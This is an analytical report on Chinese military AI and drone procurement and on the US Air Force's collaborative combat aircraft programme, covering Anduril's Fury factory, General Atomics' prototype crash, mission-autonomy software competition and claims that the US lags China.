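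The paper focuses on command, communications, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Most of the targeting requests are for software to find, identify and track objects, and a few are for assessing damage after a strike. Several are for ways to combine data from different sensors to follow ships, and many others are for detecting submarines by sonar. Units also wanted algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits. Probasco and colleagues see the naval and space requests as an effort to counter American strengths.

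Other notices have little to do with weapons. One is for a system that would monitor news and social media to predict unrest. Another describes a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces. A request for base security equipment lists over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Most of the projects have small budgets, and many have deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail.

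The study has less on swarms than its size might suggest, because the researchers left most notices on drones and robots for later papers. It does mention a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and communications for groups of different kinds of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick's later article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes a request for a command system for an unmanned vehicle "cluster" that would use a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model could have a modest role, such as turning an operator's written orders into commands, so the request does not show that the PLA wants the model to choose targets.

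### The Joint Fires Network

The Times reported that Probasco had found China trying to replicate the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that links sensors and weapons around the world so that a drone in one place can cue a strike from another. The published study does not mention this programme, and the nearest match in it is a request for a "collaborative tactical cloud", a shared network with short delays that would support reconnaissance and fire across the land, sea and air forces. Another notice is for software that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by the target's location.

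In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, the same three researchers say some requests looked "strikingly similar" to a broader Pentagon effort to connect the command centres, troops and weapons of all its services. They mention the Joint Fires Network separately, as one of several American programmes whose capabilities the PLA is also developing. Probasco may have told the Times about a tender that she has not described in print. But the published evidence better supports similarity than copying, since any large military with many sensors and missiles would want to connect them.

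### What a tender can prove

A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something and had thought about its requirements, but it does not establish that any company made a satisfactory bid, that the product worked or that soldiers used it. Probasco and colleagues state that they did not measure adoption. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and likewise could not establish that all the products they described existed.

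Public tenders are also an unrepresentative sample. They exclude classified purchases, and the PLA probably publishes them partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry, so the collection would tend to overstate software experiments and understate weapons. Outsiders also can't easily check the findings. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers chose not to cite individual documents because they are sensitive.

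Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence, because they show that the PLA found a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines award notices, of which CSET reports 2,857 for the same two years. An award does not show whether the finished system worked well.

### How private firms enter military procurement

Beijing draws civilian companies into defence work under a policy called civil-military fusion, or military-civil fusion. Traditional defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the AI the PLA wants, while China's commercial technology sector is among the strongest in the world. The government offers subsidies and tax incentives to companies that adapt their products for military use, and brings them into joint research with defence institutions.

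Public tenders let a company with no military history compete for military contracts. It can find a notice, submit a bid and, if it wins, deliver a prototype within months. McFaul and Bresnick have seen requests for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms, all made by primarily commercial companies. But many tenders require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest start-ups.

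A company's technology can reach the PLA even if the company never bids for a contract. DeepSeek makes its models openly available, so another supplier can build one into a product. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models.

In February 2026 a notice on the PLA's procurement platform announced a one-year ban on Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm of 266 people in China's coal belt, for submitting falsified documents. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, says such violations are common. A supplier prepared to falsify a bid might also exaggerate what its software can do, which is another reason not to assume that a product matches its description.

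### Obstacles to using swarms in war

PLA writers acknowledge many of the technical difficulties. Wu Minwen, a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, argues that a large swarm could lose hundreds of drones and keep fighting, but warns that an enemy might decipher the algorithms that control it. Wu recommends different encryption for different groups within the swarm. Other Chinese authors have noted that small drones are hard to integrate into existing combat systems. In 2024 specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that unmanned equipment was not yet ready to replace most soldiers.

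Jamming is one of the PLA's main arguments for swarms. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued in March 2026 that electronic warfare had limited drones in Ukraine and that AI would let the next generation overcome it by operating in swarms. But drones in a swarm still have to communicate to divide tasks, and an enemy can jam those links too.

The three CSET researchers say the PLA is short of data. Training software to recognise a foreign warship or radar requires classified images and recordings of signals, and the PLA, which has little combat experience, lacks many of them. The PLA would also have to train operators quickly and keep its drones from destroying one another.

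ISW's main criticism is that the PLA may be preparing for the wrong kind of war. Russia and Ukraine have both experimented with swarms, but cheap drones flown one at a time by operators wearing video goggles still dominate the battlefield. The PLA had invested in swarms and large, sophisticated drones before 2022, and ISW thinks the PLA has read the war in Ukraine as confirming those choices. Officers have little incentive to object, because Xi Jinping has purged more than 100 senior officials since 2022 and contradicting an established policy could end a career.

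The army could be this rigid and still publish thousands of tenders for quick experiments, because military AI is one of Xi's own priorities. An officer who orders a six-month software trial is following policy, but arguing that swarms are a mistake would challenge it.

ISW acknowledges that the PLA might be right and develop a more effective form of drone warfare than that seen in Ukraine. It also lists signs that would indicate a change of course: buying far more simple attack drones, training large numbers of operators and creating drone companies within ordinary army brigades.

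## Anduril's Fury and the US Air Force's drone wingmen

On 23 March 2026 Anduril began building a drone wingman called Fury at a new factory in Ohio. The New York Times described this as a US countermove to the Beijing parade, and one defence official told the paper that starting three months early was part of an effort to close the gap with China. But the US Air Force had been planning to buy drone wingmen since 2022, and Anduril had announced the factory, with a start date of July 2026, about eight months before the parade. At most, the parade could explain the early start.

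### The programme before the parade

The Air Force wants drone wingmen, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), partly because crewed fighters are expensive and carry few weapons. An F-35 can hold only a few missiles inside its body, and hanging more under its wings makes it easier for radar to detect. According to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026), a wingman could carry extra missiles for the fighter, or fly ahead of it as a scout, a jammer or a decoy.

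Five companies bid to build the first batch, which the Air Force calls Increment 1. In April 2024 the Air Force kept two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, the maker of the Predator and Reaper drones, and paid them to build and test aircraft close to a production standard. It planned to make the production decision in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026, according to its announcement, *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. It already wanted at least 1,000 aircraft eventually. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, told Congress to expect more than 100 from the first batch and a final fleet of 1,000 to 2,000.

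General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew on 27 August 2025, a week before the parade. Anduril's YFQ-44A, the military version of Fury, followed in October. Anduril put the time from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up" at 556 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. That count begins in spring 2024, around the time of the award. The Fury design is older, as Blue Force Technologies created it before Anduril bought the company.

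General Atomics designed its drone for endurance and gave it an internal weapons bay, while Fury carries its weapons externally and can make tighter turns. Neither aircraft is supersonic, according to available estimates.

### How a pilot directs a wingman

A drone wingman runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy software handles take-off, level flight, following a route and landing. Mission autonomy software decides how the drone manoeuvres and carries out its task, so a pilot in another aircraft can give it a short instruction instead of steering it. FlightGlobal describes a test in which an F-22 pilot directed an older jet drone, standing in for a CCA, to fly a combat air patrol and carry out other tasks against airborne threats.

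If a fighter pilot orders two drones to patrol an area, the mission software divides the area between them and plans routes around any no-fly zones. If one drone detects an unknown aircraft, the software can change both routes so that one drone investigates while the other covers the gap. The flight software then works out how to move the control surfaces to follow the new routes. The pilot can keep flying the fighter without giving another order.

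If the unknown aircraft turns out to be hostile, the software can move a drone into position for a shot. Defense News (2026) reported that Air Force officials have repeatedly said a human operator decides whether to fire. A wingman used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the Air Force describes both aircraft as semi-autonomous.

The division of work is less clear in descriptions of the software. FlightGlobal wrote that Hivemind, Shield AI's mission program, would handle tasks such as targeting and using air-to-air weapons. This is compatible with the officials' account if the program finds a target and calculates the shot, then waits for approval. But the officials were describing how the Air Force intends to operate the aircraft, and their assurance leaves open whether the software could fire without approval.

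The Air Force has not settled how many drones one pilot can supervise in combat, or how much authority the software should have when communications fail. Army Recognition judges that these questions increasingly look harder than building the aircraft.

### The factory in Ohio

The factory, which Anduril calls Arsenal-1, stands among fields about 20 miles outside Columbus, near Rickenbacker airport. Reporters who toured it a few days before production began saw a large, mostly empty hall with 22 workstations and a few cubicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026).

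Workers assemble the aircraft's structure at the first four stations, then install the hydraulics, fuel lines and electronics. They add the landing gear about halfway along the line, followed by the wings and the engine. At the last few stations, workers test the aircraft while it stands on its own wheels. About 30 people, trained at Anduril's sites in California, were building the first batches. The company expected to employ 250 at the factory by the end of 2026 and 4,000 within a decade.

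The production line started without any automation. John Malone, who runs production of Anduril's aircraft, said the process could be simple because the aircraft was simple. A large robot for fitting wings would also be very hard to change later. Workers can move everything on the line, which makes it easier to use the space for other products. Anduril expected to make drone interceptors, cruise missiles and something classified at the site by the end of the year.

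Anduril says that 94 percent of Fury's components are commercially available, and the aircraft uses a business jet engine. In Defense One's *Anduril*, an interview published shortly before production began, the engineering executive Jason Levin argued that having several suppliers keeps prices down and would let the company build hundreds of aircraft. But Anduril counts about 5,000 different parts in the aircraft. If the percentage refers to these, about 300 are not commercially available, and a shortage of any one of them could halt production.

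Anduril aims to build 50 aircraft a year at first and hopes to reach 150 by hiring more people and adding shifts. With 250 working days a year, building 50 means finishing one every five working days. If each of the line's 22 stations holds one aircraft, each aircraft spends 110 working days on the line, or about five months. Running three shifts a day instead of one would triple output without changing the number of working hours each aircraft spends at a station.

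The first Ohio-built Fury came off the line on 27 July, 18 weeks after production began. That is slightly faster than each aircraft needs to be built for the factory to make 50 a year. The July aircraft shows that the process works, but not yet that the factory can sustain that rate, because moving one aircraft along an otherwise empty line is much easier than keeping 22 moving at once.

Anduril built all this before it had a production contract. It had made earlier aircraft at its California headquarters, and the Air Force could still have chosen General Atomics alone.

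### The crash of a General Atomics prototype

On 6 April, two weeks after production began in Ohio, a General Atomics YFQ-42A drone crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company blamed the autopilot for miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot needs both values to judge how strongly an aircraft will respond to its control surfaces. If they are wrong, the autopilot may correct too much or too little.

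The YFQ-42A had a new autopilot. David Alexander, who heads General Atomics' aircraft business, told Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed one that could make a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, which requires the limits on each command to change with the aircraft's speed. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights when Alexander spoke.

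General Atomics changed the software, the Air Force reviewed the change, and the drone was flying again by 21 May. The fault was in the software that keeps the aircraft in the air, so the crash has little bearing on whether mission software can be trusted with a patrol or an attack.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and other advanced aircraft, said the episode supported the decision to accept more risk in testing to reduce it in operations. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* also quotes Helfrich as saying that the programme as a whole lost no time, because an Air Force unit held an exercise with Anduril's aircraft in the week of the crash. This is a fair argument for testing aircraft with nobody aboard, but a weaker defence of the timetable. The Air Force ordered the General Atomics drone into production less than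 four weeks after the announcement that flights had resumed, which left little time to find other faults in the new autopilot.

The Fury exercise was a step forward because Air Force personnel ran everything, whereas Anduril's staff had run earlier flights. The unit's commander said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* that no engineer or test pilot controlled the aircraft on any sortie.

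### The June contracts and the size of the fleet

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, although earlier reports had suggested it would choose a single winner. The two drones became the FQ-42 and FQ-44, dropping the Y that marks a prototype. The contracts cover the first three production lots, and the Air Force has not said how it will divide them. Helfrich told reporters that the numbers would depend partly on how well each company delivered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

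The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. General Atomics says in *GA-ASI Highlights CCA Leadership at Farnborough* that it can build six a month, or 72 a year. This table shows how long each total would take if the factories ran at their stated rates from the first day, although no new factory starts at its full rate.

| Production | Aircraft a year | Years to build 150 | Years to build 1,000 |
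|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, first goal | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| General Atomics | 72 | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Anduril, with added shifts | 150 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Both, with Anduril at 50 | 122 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Both, with Anduril at 150 | 222 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

The order for 150 aircraft is small compared with what the two companies can build. Army Recognition gives the deadline as October 2030, the start of the 2031 fiscal year, a little over four years after the first Ohio-built aircraft. To meet it, the companies would together have to average about 36 aircraft a year, which either could build alone. At that pace, the full fleet of 1,000 would take about 28 years. To get it much sooner, the Air Force would have to order far more aircraft each year or add later designs.

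The larger number is less firm. Army Recognition traces it to an assumption that each advanced fighter would have two drones, and says it was never a funded purchasing plan. The Air Force repeated the figure in June as its intention.

Money matters more than factory space for now. The exact price of a CCA is classified, but Helfrich said it met the goal of costing at most a third as much as an F-35, or less than about $30 million. At that ceiling, 150 aircraft would cost $4.5 billion and 1,000 would cost $30 billion. Earlier estimates were as low as $5 million each. The Air Force requested nearly $1 billion to buy CCAs in fiscal 2027, plus about $1.4 billion for development. If all the purchase money went to aircraft at the ceiling price, it would buy about 33, close to the yearly average needed to meet the 2030 deadline.

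### The contest for the mission software

The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. If each manufacturer supplied a program that worked only on its own drone, the Air Force would have to return to that company for every improvement. To avoid this, it created the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that every vendor's mission software must follow.

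A mission program sends commands such as turn or climb in the common format, and the aircraft's own flight software determines how to carry them out. In theory, the Air Force can then move a program from Anduril's aircraft to General Atomics', or replace one program with another, without redesigning either drone.

Flight tests began in February 2026. Sidekick, made by the established supplier Collins Aerospace, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that Anduril's aircraft flew with Hivemind and then switched in the air to Lattice, Anduril's own program.

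In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Helfrich said the tests proved that the service was not tied to one vendor. The switch in flight is good evidence that one aircraft can run two companies' programs. There was less evidence that a program can be moved between aircraft, because Sidekick had flown on only one of the prototypes and Hivemind on only the other. But Hivemind had flown on several other types of aircraft, including an older General Atomics jet.

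When it awarded the production contracts in June, the Air Force also chose six companies that can sell it mission software over the next six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, won money for a first six-month stage of development. The Air Force will then compare their progress and keep two, or perhaps only one, for another six months. It plans to choose the main software supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027, and the winner's software must be good enough for initial operational use by then.

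The first stage runs until about the middle of December 2026. The Air Force had announced no result by 5 December.

Anduril builds one of the two aircraft and is competing to supply the software for both. If its Lattice software wins, it may fly General Atomics' drones; otherwise, Anduril may deliver Furies that run a competitor's program. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a vendor receives its full licence fee only if its software meets its users' needs.

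### Trials and expansion since July

Fury fired its first missile, an AIM-120, in July 2026. Fighters use the AIM-120 against aircraft beyond visual range, but this one carried no explosive and the target was simulated. The test showed that the drone could release the weapon and that the chain of commands leading to the shot worked. It did not test whether the drone could find and hit an aircraft that was trying to escape.

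Later that month the Air Force announced that Fury had flown several sorties with crewed fighters at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) links the exercise to the Agile Combat Employment doctrine, under which the Air Force would spread its aircraft across many bases so that an enemy could not destroy them all at once. The crews worked through simulated scenarios to develop basic tactics.

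By September Fury had also flown alongside F-35s. Newdick (2026) explained in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril was still working towards a demonstration in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft operate as a team. A shared flight does not prove that the pilots were directing the drone, and the same is true of the film of China's GJ-11 with J-20 fighters.

General Atomics has also been expanding. In October it brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to make fuselages for the FQ-42. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, attributes the arrangement to a surge in Air Force demand over the next six years. This suggests the company expects orders well beyond the 150 aircraft, which its existing factory could build in just over two years.

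The Air Force is considering what to buy in the second batch, Increment 2. It first imagined stealthier, more expensive aircraft, but reopened the question after war games indicated that large numbers of cheaper ones would be more valuable in the Pacific. Nine companies received contracts for early designs in December 2025. Up to six designs could go forward, and this phase could finish by May 2027, according to Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead*.

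### What the parade could have changed

Anduril brought its production date forward twice. Its head of production, Keith Flynn, told reporters on the March tour that the company first planned to open the factory in early 2027 and then moved the date to mid-2026, Janes reported. The January 2025 announcement, which Expansion Solutions Magazine reproduced, already gave July 2026 as the start of production, so Anduril made the larger change, of about six months, well before China showed its drones.

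The second change fits the official's account better. In January 2026, four months after the parade, Anduril said it planned to start production by the second quarter of the year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio*. It started in late March. Pressure from the Pentagon after the parade could explain the difference of about three months.

Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry. The Air Force was about to choose between its aircraft and a rival's, and a working production line would have helped persuade officials that the company could deliver. Construction may also have gone well. The war in Iran can't be the original reason for the change, because it began in February 2026, after Anduril had announced the earlier date. Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) does mention the rate at which the war was using up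 American munitions as another source of urgency.

The official's statement could be true even if the parade had no effect. The Air Force designed the programme with China in mind from the beginning. In its April 2024 announcement, it spoke of meeting "the pacing challenge", the Pentagon's usual phrase for China. Anything that speeds up the programme is therefore part of an effort to close the gap, whatever prompted it. The Times called the factory a countermove, which implies a more direct reaction to the parade than the official's words support.

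The parade could more plausibly have influenced decisions the Air Force made after it. In March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*, officials were still reconsidering how many aircraft to buy. By the end of April, the plan for the first years had risen from about 100 aircraft to more than 150. The request for development money was also about 60 percent higher than the $891 million Congress had provided for CCAs the year before. In June the Air Force chose two manufacturers, though it could have chosen only one. It described the contracts as four months early, but they still fell within the fiscal year it had named in 2024.

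No public explanation of these decisions mentions the parade. Troy Meink, the current Air Force secretary, said in March that the service wanted to build weapons of all kinds much faster because planners had never expected to face thousands of ballistic missiles, "particularly from smaller countries".

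## The Pentagon's judgement that the US trails China

Three unnamed officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon thought its programme for unmanned combat drones lagged behind China's. Talk of closing a gap with China rests on this judgement, which the Pentagon has not published. The article does not say how large the lag is, how the officials measured it or which aircraft they compared. It also does not extend the judgement to targeting software or to military AI as a whole.

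The judgement follows a description of drones that could fly into battle beside fighter jets, so the officials probably meant drone wingmen and perhaps the larger jets that China showed with them. They were describing the position after the September 2025 parade. Since then the US Air Force has ordered both of its wingmen into production, and one has fired a missile, so the judgement could be out of date even if it was reasonable in autumn 2025.

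### The two countries compared

This table compares China and the United States on eight measures, since a country can lead on some and trail on others. It uses only public evidence.

| Measure | China | United States | Who seems ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs shown | Two wingmen, two fighter-sized jets and a stealth flying wing in Beijing; more at Zhuhai | Two wingmen, plus early design contracts for nine companies | China |
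| Aircraft flown | GJ-11, GJ-21, CH-7 and FH-97A; nobody had seen the four new parade jets fly by the time of the parade | Both wingmen, one of them alongside F-35s | US in wingmen, China in stealth flying wings |
| Ordered or in service | GJ-11 in service, according to state media; no public fleet or order figures | More than 150 wingmen planned by the end of the decade; none operational yet | Unclear |
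| Factory capacity | No public figure for combat jets | 122 to 222 wingmen a year, if both makers meet their goals | China in small drones, unclear in jets |
| Parts and batteries | Makes most of the world's supply | Still replacing Chinese parts | China |
| Software | Mostly manufacturers' claims | Three companies' mission programs tested in flight | US, on thin evidence |
| Combat experience | No known strikes by the PLA's own armed drones | Armed drones in combat since 2001, but no wingmen | US |
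| Money | No public figure for drones or military AI | $13.4 billion requested for fiscal 2026, far more for 2027 | Unclear |

Counting known drone designs favours a country that displays them in parades over one that keeps them secret. The US Air Force acknowledged the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, only in 2009, after photographs of it in Afghanistan had circulated. The United States has also developed combat drones and then decided not to buy them. In July 2013 the X-47B, a tailless stealth drone that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, landed on an aircraft carrier, 13 years before the Chinese navy reported that the GJ-21 had landed on a ship. The US Navy has no equivalent of the GJ-21 today because it later chose to buy a tanker drone, the MQ-25, instead of a combat version, not because the United States was unable to build one.

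The most useful missing number is how many advanced drones Chinese units have. The satellite image of three GJ-11s in Tibet gives a minimum of three, and no public source gives a maximum. The American total is easier to follow because the Air Force announces its orders, though orders don't show how many drones are in service.

If "unmanned combat drones" includes slow propeller aircraft, the United States has more than two decades of experience that China lacks. American crews have carried out strikes with Predators and Reapers in several wars, while the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. But much of that American experience was against enemies who could not shoot back effectively. In spring 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, and a war over Taiwan would involve much stronger air defences. Neither country has used a drone wingman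 in war.

The experience has also produced the kind of data the PLA is short of. The New York Times reports that Ukraine has begun sharing its battlefield data with companies including Palantir, the American company that runs Maven. Emelia Probasco told the newspaper that much of the American advantage with Maven came from the amount of data and the skill of its users, but she suspected that China already has something similar, so this lead may not be large.

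### China's manufacturing lead

The best argument for the judgement is China's manufacturing capacity. The New York Times wrote, without attributing the claim to a source, that China "clearly leads" in this area.

China's lead began with civilian products. DJI, based in Shenzhen, sells most of the world's consumer and commercial drones (about 70 percent or more, by common estimates). Its suppliers make huge numbers of motors, cameras, radios and circuit boards, many of which also work in small attack drones. China also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about nine tenths of the strong rare-earth magnets used in compact electric motors. A Chinese arms company can buy all these parts from nearby factories that already sell to millions of customers. An American company that wants to avoid Chinese parts has to find suppliers that have few customers and therefore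 charge more.

China can also use this position to pressure American manufacturers. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which bought its batteries from a Chinese supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect to have new suppliers until the following spring.

The Pentagon has found the same dependence in its own purchases. Travis Metz, who runs its Drone Dominance programme for small attack drones, discussed the problem with Reuters in July 2026. *Пентагон визнав* (2026), a summary of the interview on the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, reports his admission that the "vast majority" of drones in the programme's previous phase probably had Chinese motors. The programme's purpose was to build a domestic industry, so the admission is strong evidence of how hard Chinese parts are to avoid.

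But a lead in small drones does not guarantee a lead in the kind of aircraft shown in the parade. A fighter-sized drone needs a jet engine, a stealthy airframe, weapons bays and sensors, and a quadcopter factory makes none of these. China also has a large military aircraft industry, which built the J-20 stealth fighter. The J-20 first flew in 2011, and outside estimates now put the fleet in the hundreds. That record is better evidence than DJI's sales that China could produce large numbers of uncrewed combat jets, though it does not show that China has started.

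### Slow American purchasing

American officials describe slow purchasing as a weakness. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the US military's Joint Staff, told reporters in April 2026 that drones and the defences against them now change within weeks, while American defence production usually takes years (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026).

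The Senate Appropriations Committee has reached a similar view. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that US military operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". It also says that Congress passed a one-off package in July 2025 that included about $150 billion for defence, but that almost a year later the Pentagon had legally committed only half of that money.

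The committee has its own motive, since it wants Congress to fund defence through the annual bills it writes. The figure is still a useful warning that a large budget does not quickly produce many drones.

### Reasons to doubt the judgement

The parade is weak evidence that China leads in usable weapons, since it included at least one mock-up and the newest jets may have belonged to a test unit. The Pentagon may have better evidence from satellites, intercepted communications or spies. If so, none of it is public, so outsiders cannot check how officials weighed it.

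On 21 April 2026, nine days after the article appeared, the Pentagon asked for more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them. The timing does not prove that anyone planned the disclosure, and officials can believe in a threat that also helps their budget. But neither government has much reason to correct an exaggerated account of Chinese progress, because China benefits from looking strong and the Pentagon is more likely to get funding if Congress thinks China is strong.

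The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons in this way before. In July 1955, Soviet Bison bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. By the usual account, the same aircraft circled back and passed again, so observers counted far more than existed. American analysts then estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could make and forecast a fleet of many hundreds by about 1960. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and found far fewer on its airfields. The Soviet government had built only a fraction of the bombers its factories might have produced.

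The "missile gap" followed, after the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. Some American analysts predicted that the Soviets would have 500 such missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, US intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to reduce its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead throughout, and later evidence suggested that only about four Soviet launchers had been operational.

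In both cases the Soviet weapon was real, but the analysts wrongly assumed that Moscow would build as many as its factories could produce. Someone who infers a large fleet of combat drones from the Beijing parade and China's factories makes the same assumption.

The comparison is imperfect because China's industrial strength is much easier to observe than the Soviet Union's was, and China sometimes does move from a prototype to mass production, as it did with the J-20. US intelligence has also erred in the other direction, forecasting too few Soviet missiles for much of the 1960s, after the missile gap disappeared. The precedent therefore does not justify assuming that the Pentagon is exaggerating, but it is a reason to ask for counts of aircraft at operational bases.

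The public evidence best supports the judgement on the variety of combat drones that China had shown by September 2025 and its capacity to make drones cheaply. There is much weaker support for the claim that Chinese units had more usable drone wingmen than US units, because no public evidence shows that they had any outside a test unit.

### What officials have said since April 2026

Later official statements are similar to the judgement but make different comparisons. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) reports that Metz said the United States is in the earliest and hardest phase of building a drone industry. Metz was comparing American small attack drones with Ukraine's, not combat jets with China's. His statement supports the general complaint about American manufacturing but doesn't confirm what the three officials said.

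In August, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, warned that China could overtake the United States in the technological race and so endanger American economic and military superiority, according to a paraphrase by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026). If the paraphrase is accurate, the warning implies that the United States is still ahead. But Michael was speaking about technology in general, so the United States could lead overall and still trail in combat drones.

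RIA Novosti's *США отстают от России и Китая в производстве боевых дронов, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), from 31 October, summarises a Bloomberg report that the United States lags in producing cheap military drones and is starting "practically from scratch". The headline omits "cheap", so it refers to combat drones in general. It broadens a narrow claim about production into one about weapons, as RT's version of the article in April did.

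### From Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The United States had been trying to buy drones in large numbers before the parade. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to counter China by fielding thousands of "attritable" drones, meaning ones cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them, within two years. According to press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds by the August 2025 deadline.

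An opinion article in Defense One (2026) blames Replicator's trouble on the lack of a permanent office and steady funding, and says members of Congress criticised its stalled progress. The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

DAWG works with US special operations forces to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called it a "pathfinder" that tries out systems and gives the companies that make them immediate feedback. The armed services will run many of the resulting programmes. Whitney said the Pentagon wants to fund the group with research money because it expects to keep changing what it buys. Research money can pay for small batches of a drone, while procurement money suits large orders of a settled design.

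This could correct one of Replicator's weaknesses by giving new drones a permanent testing office. It does not solve the problem of turning successful tests into large orders, which still depend on the services and their budgets.

### The Drone Dominance programme

Drone Dominance is a $1.1 billion programme to buy small one-way attack drones, which explode when they hit their targets, and to create American factories that can make them. Companies bring their drones to trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly them, and the best performers win orders.

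According to *Пентагон визнав*, the programme will have ordered fewer than 200,000 drones by February 2027. Metz estimates that Ukraine will make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month, a rate that would match the American total in about 12 days. He argues that going from nothing to 200,000 is much harder than expanding afterwards. This is plausible because the first orders have to pay for new factories and suppliers.

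The programme also has to remove Chinese parts while it increases output. Rules published on 23 July set a fully domestic supply chain as the final goal. Drones from the 19 companies in the second Gauntlet, planned for August at Fort Carson in Colorado, could not contain banned components such as Chinese motors or batteries. Stricter rules should make American production less vulnerable to a Chinese embargo, but they leave manufacturers with fewer suppliers in the meantime.

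Six of the companies invited were Ukrainian. All six had formed or were forming joint ventures with American manufacturers, a condition for future orders. General Cherry, for example, is working with Wilcox Industries of New Hampshire. The Pentagon hopes these ventures will bring Ukraine's wartime experience into American factories. None of this would produce a rival to the jets in the Beijing parade, although large numbers of cheap drones might be more useful in some battles.

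### Hegseth's January 2026 directive

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed every branch of the US military to adopt AI, saying they needed to "accelerate like hell". The accompanying strategy set up seven leading projects. One, Swarm Forge, brings combat units together with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with and against AI. Others cover planning, simulation, intelligence and office work.

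In it, Hegseth also said he wanted the military to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The contract language became part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The directive addresses the complaint about slow purchasing more directly than the shortage of factories, because it can shorten approvals but can't produce motors or batteries.

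Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It would be a "sub-unified" command, meaning it would sit beneath one of the military's existing major commands. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill for 2027 would go further and permit a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

### Which budget the $13 billion belongs to

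The New York Times attributed its figure of more than $13 billion to the Pentagon's "latest budget". The figure matches the $13.4 billion request for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026). The Pentagon made that request in 2025, before the parade, so it can't have been a response to what China showed there.

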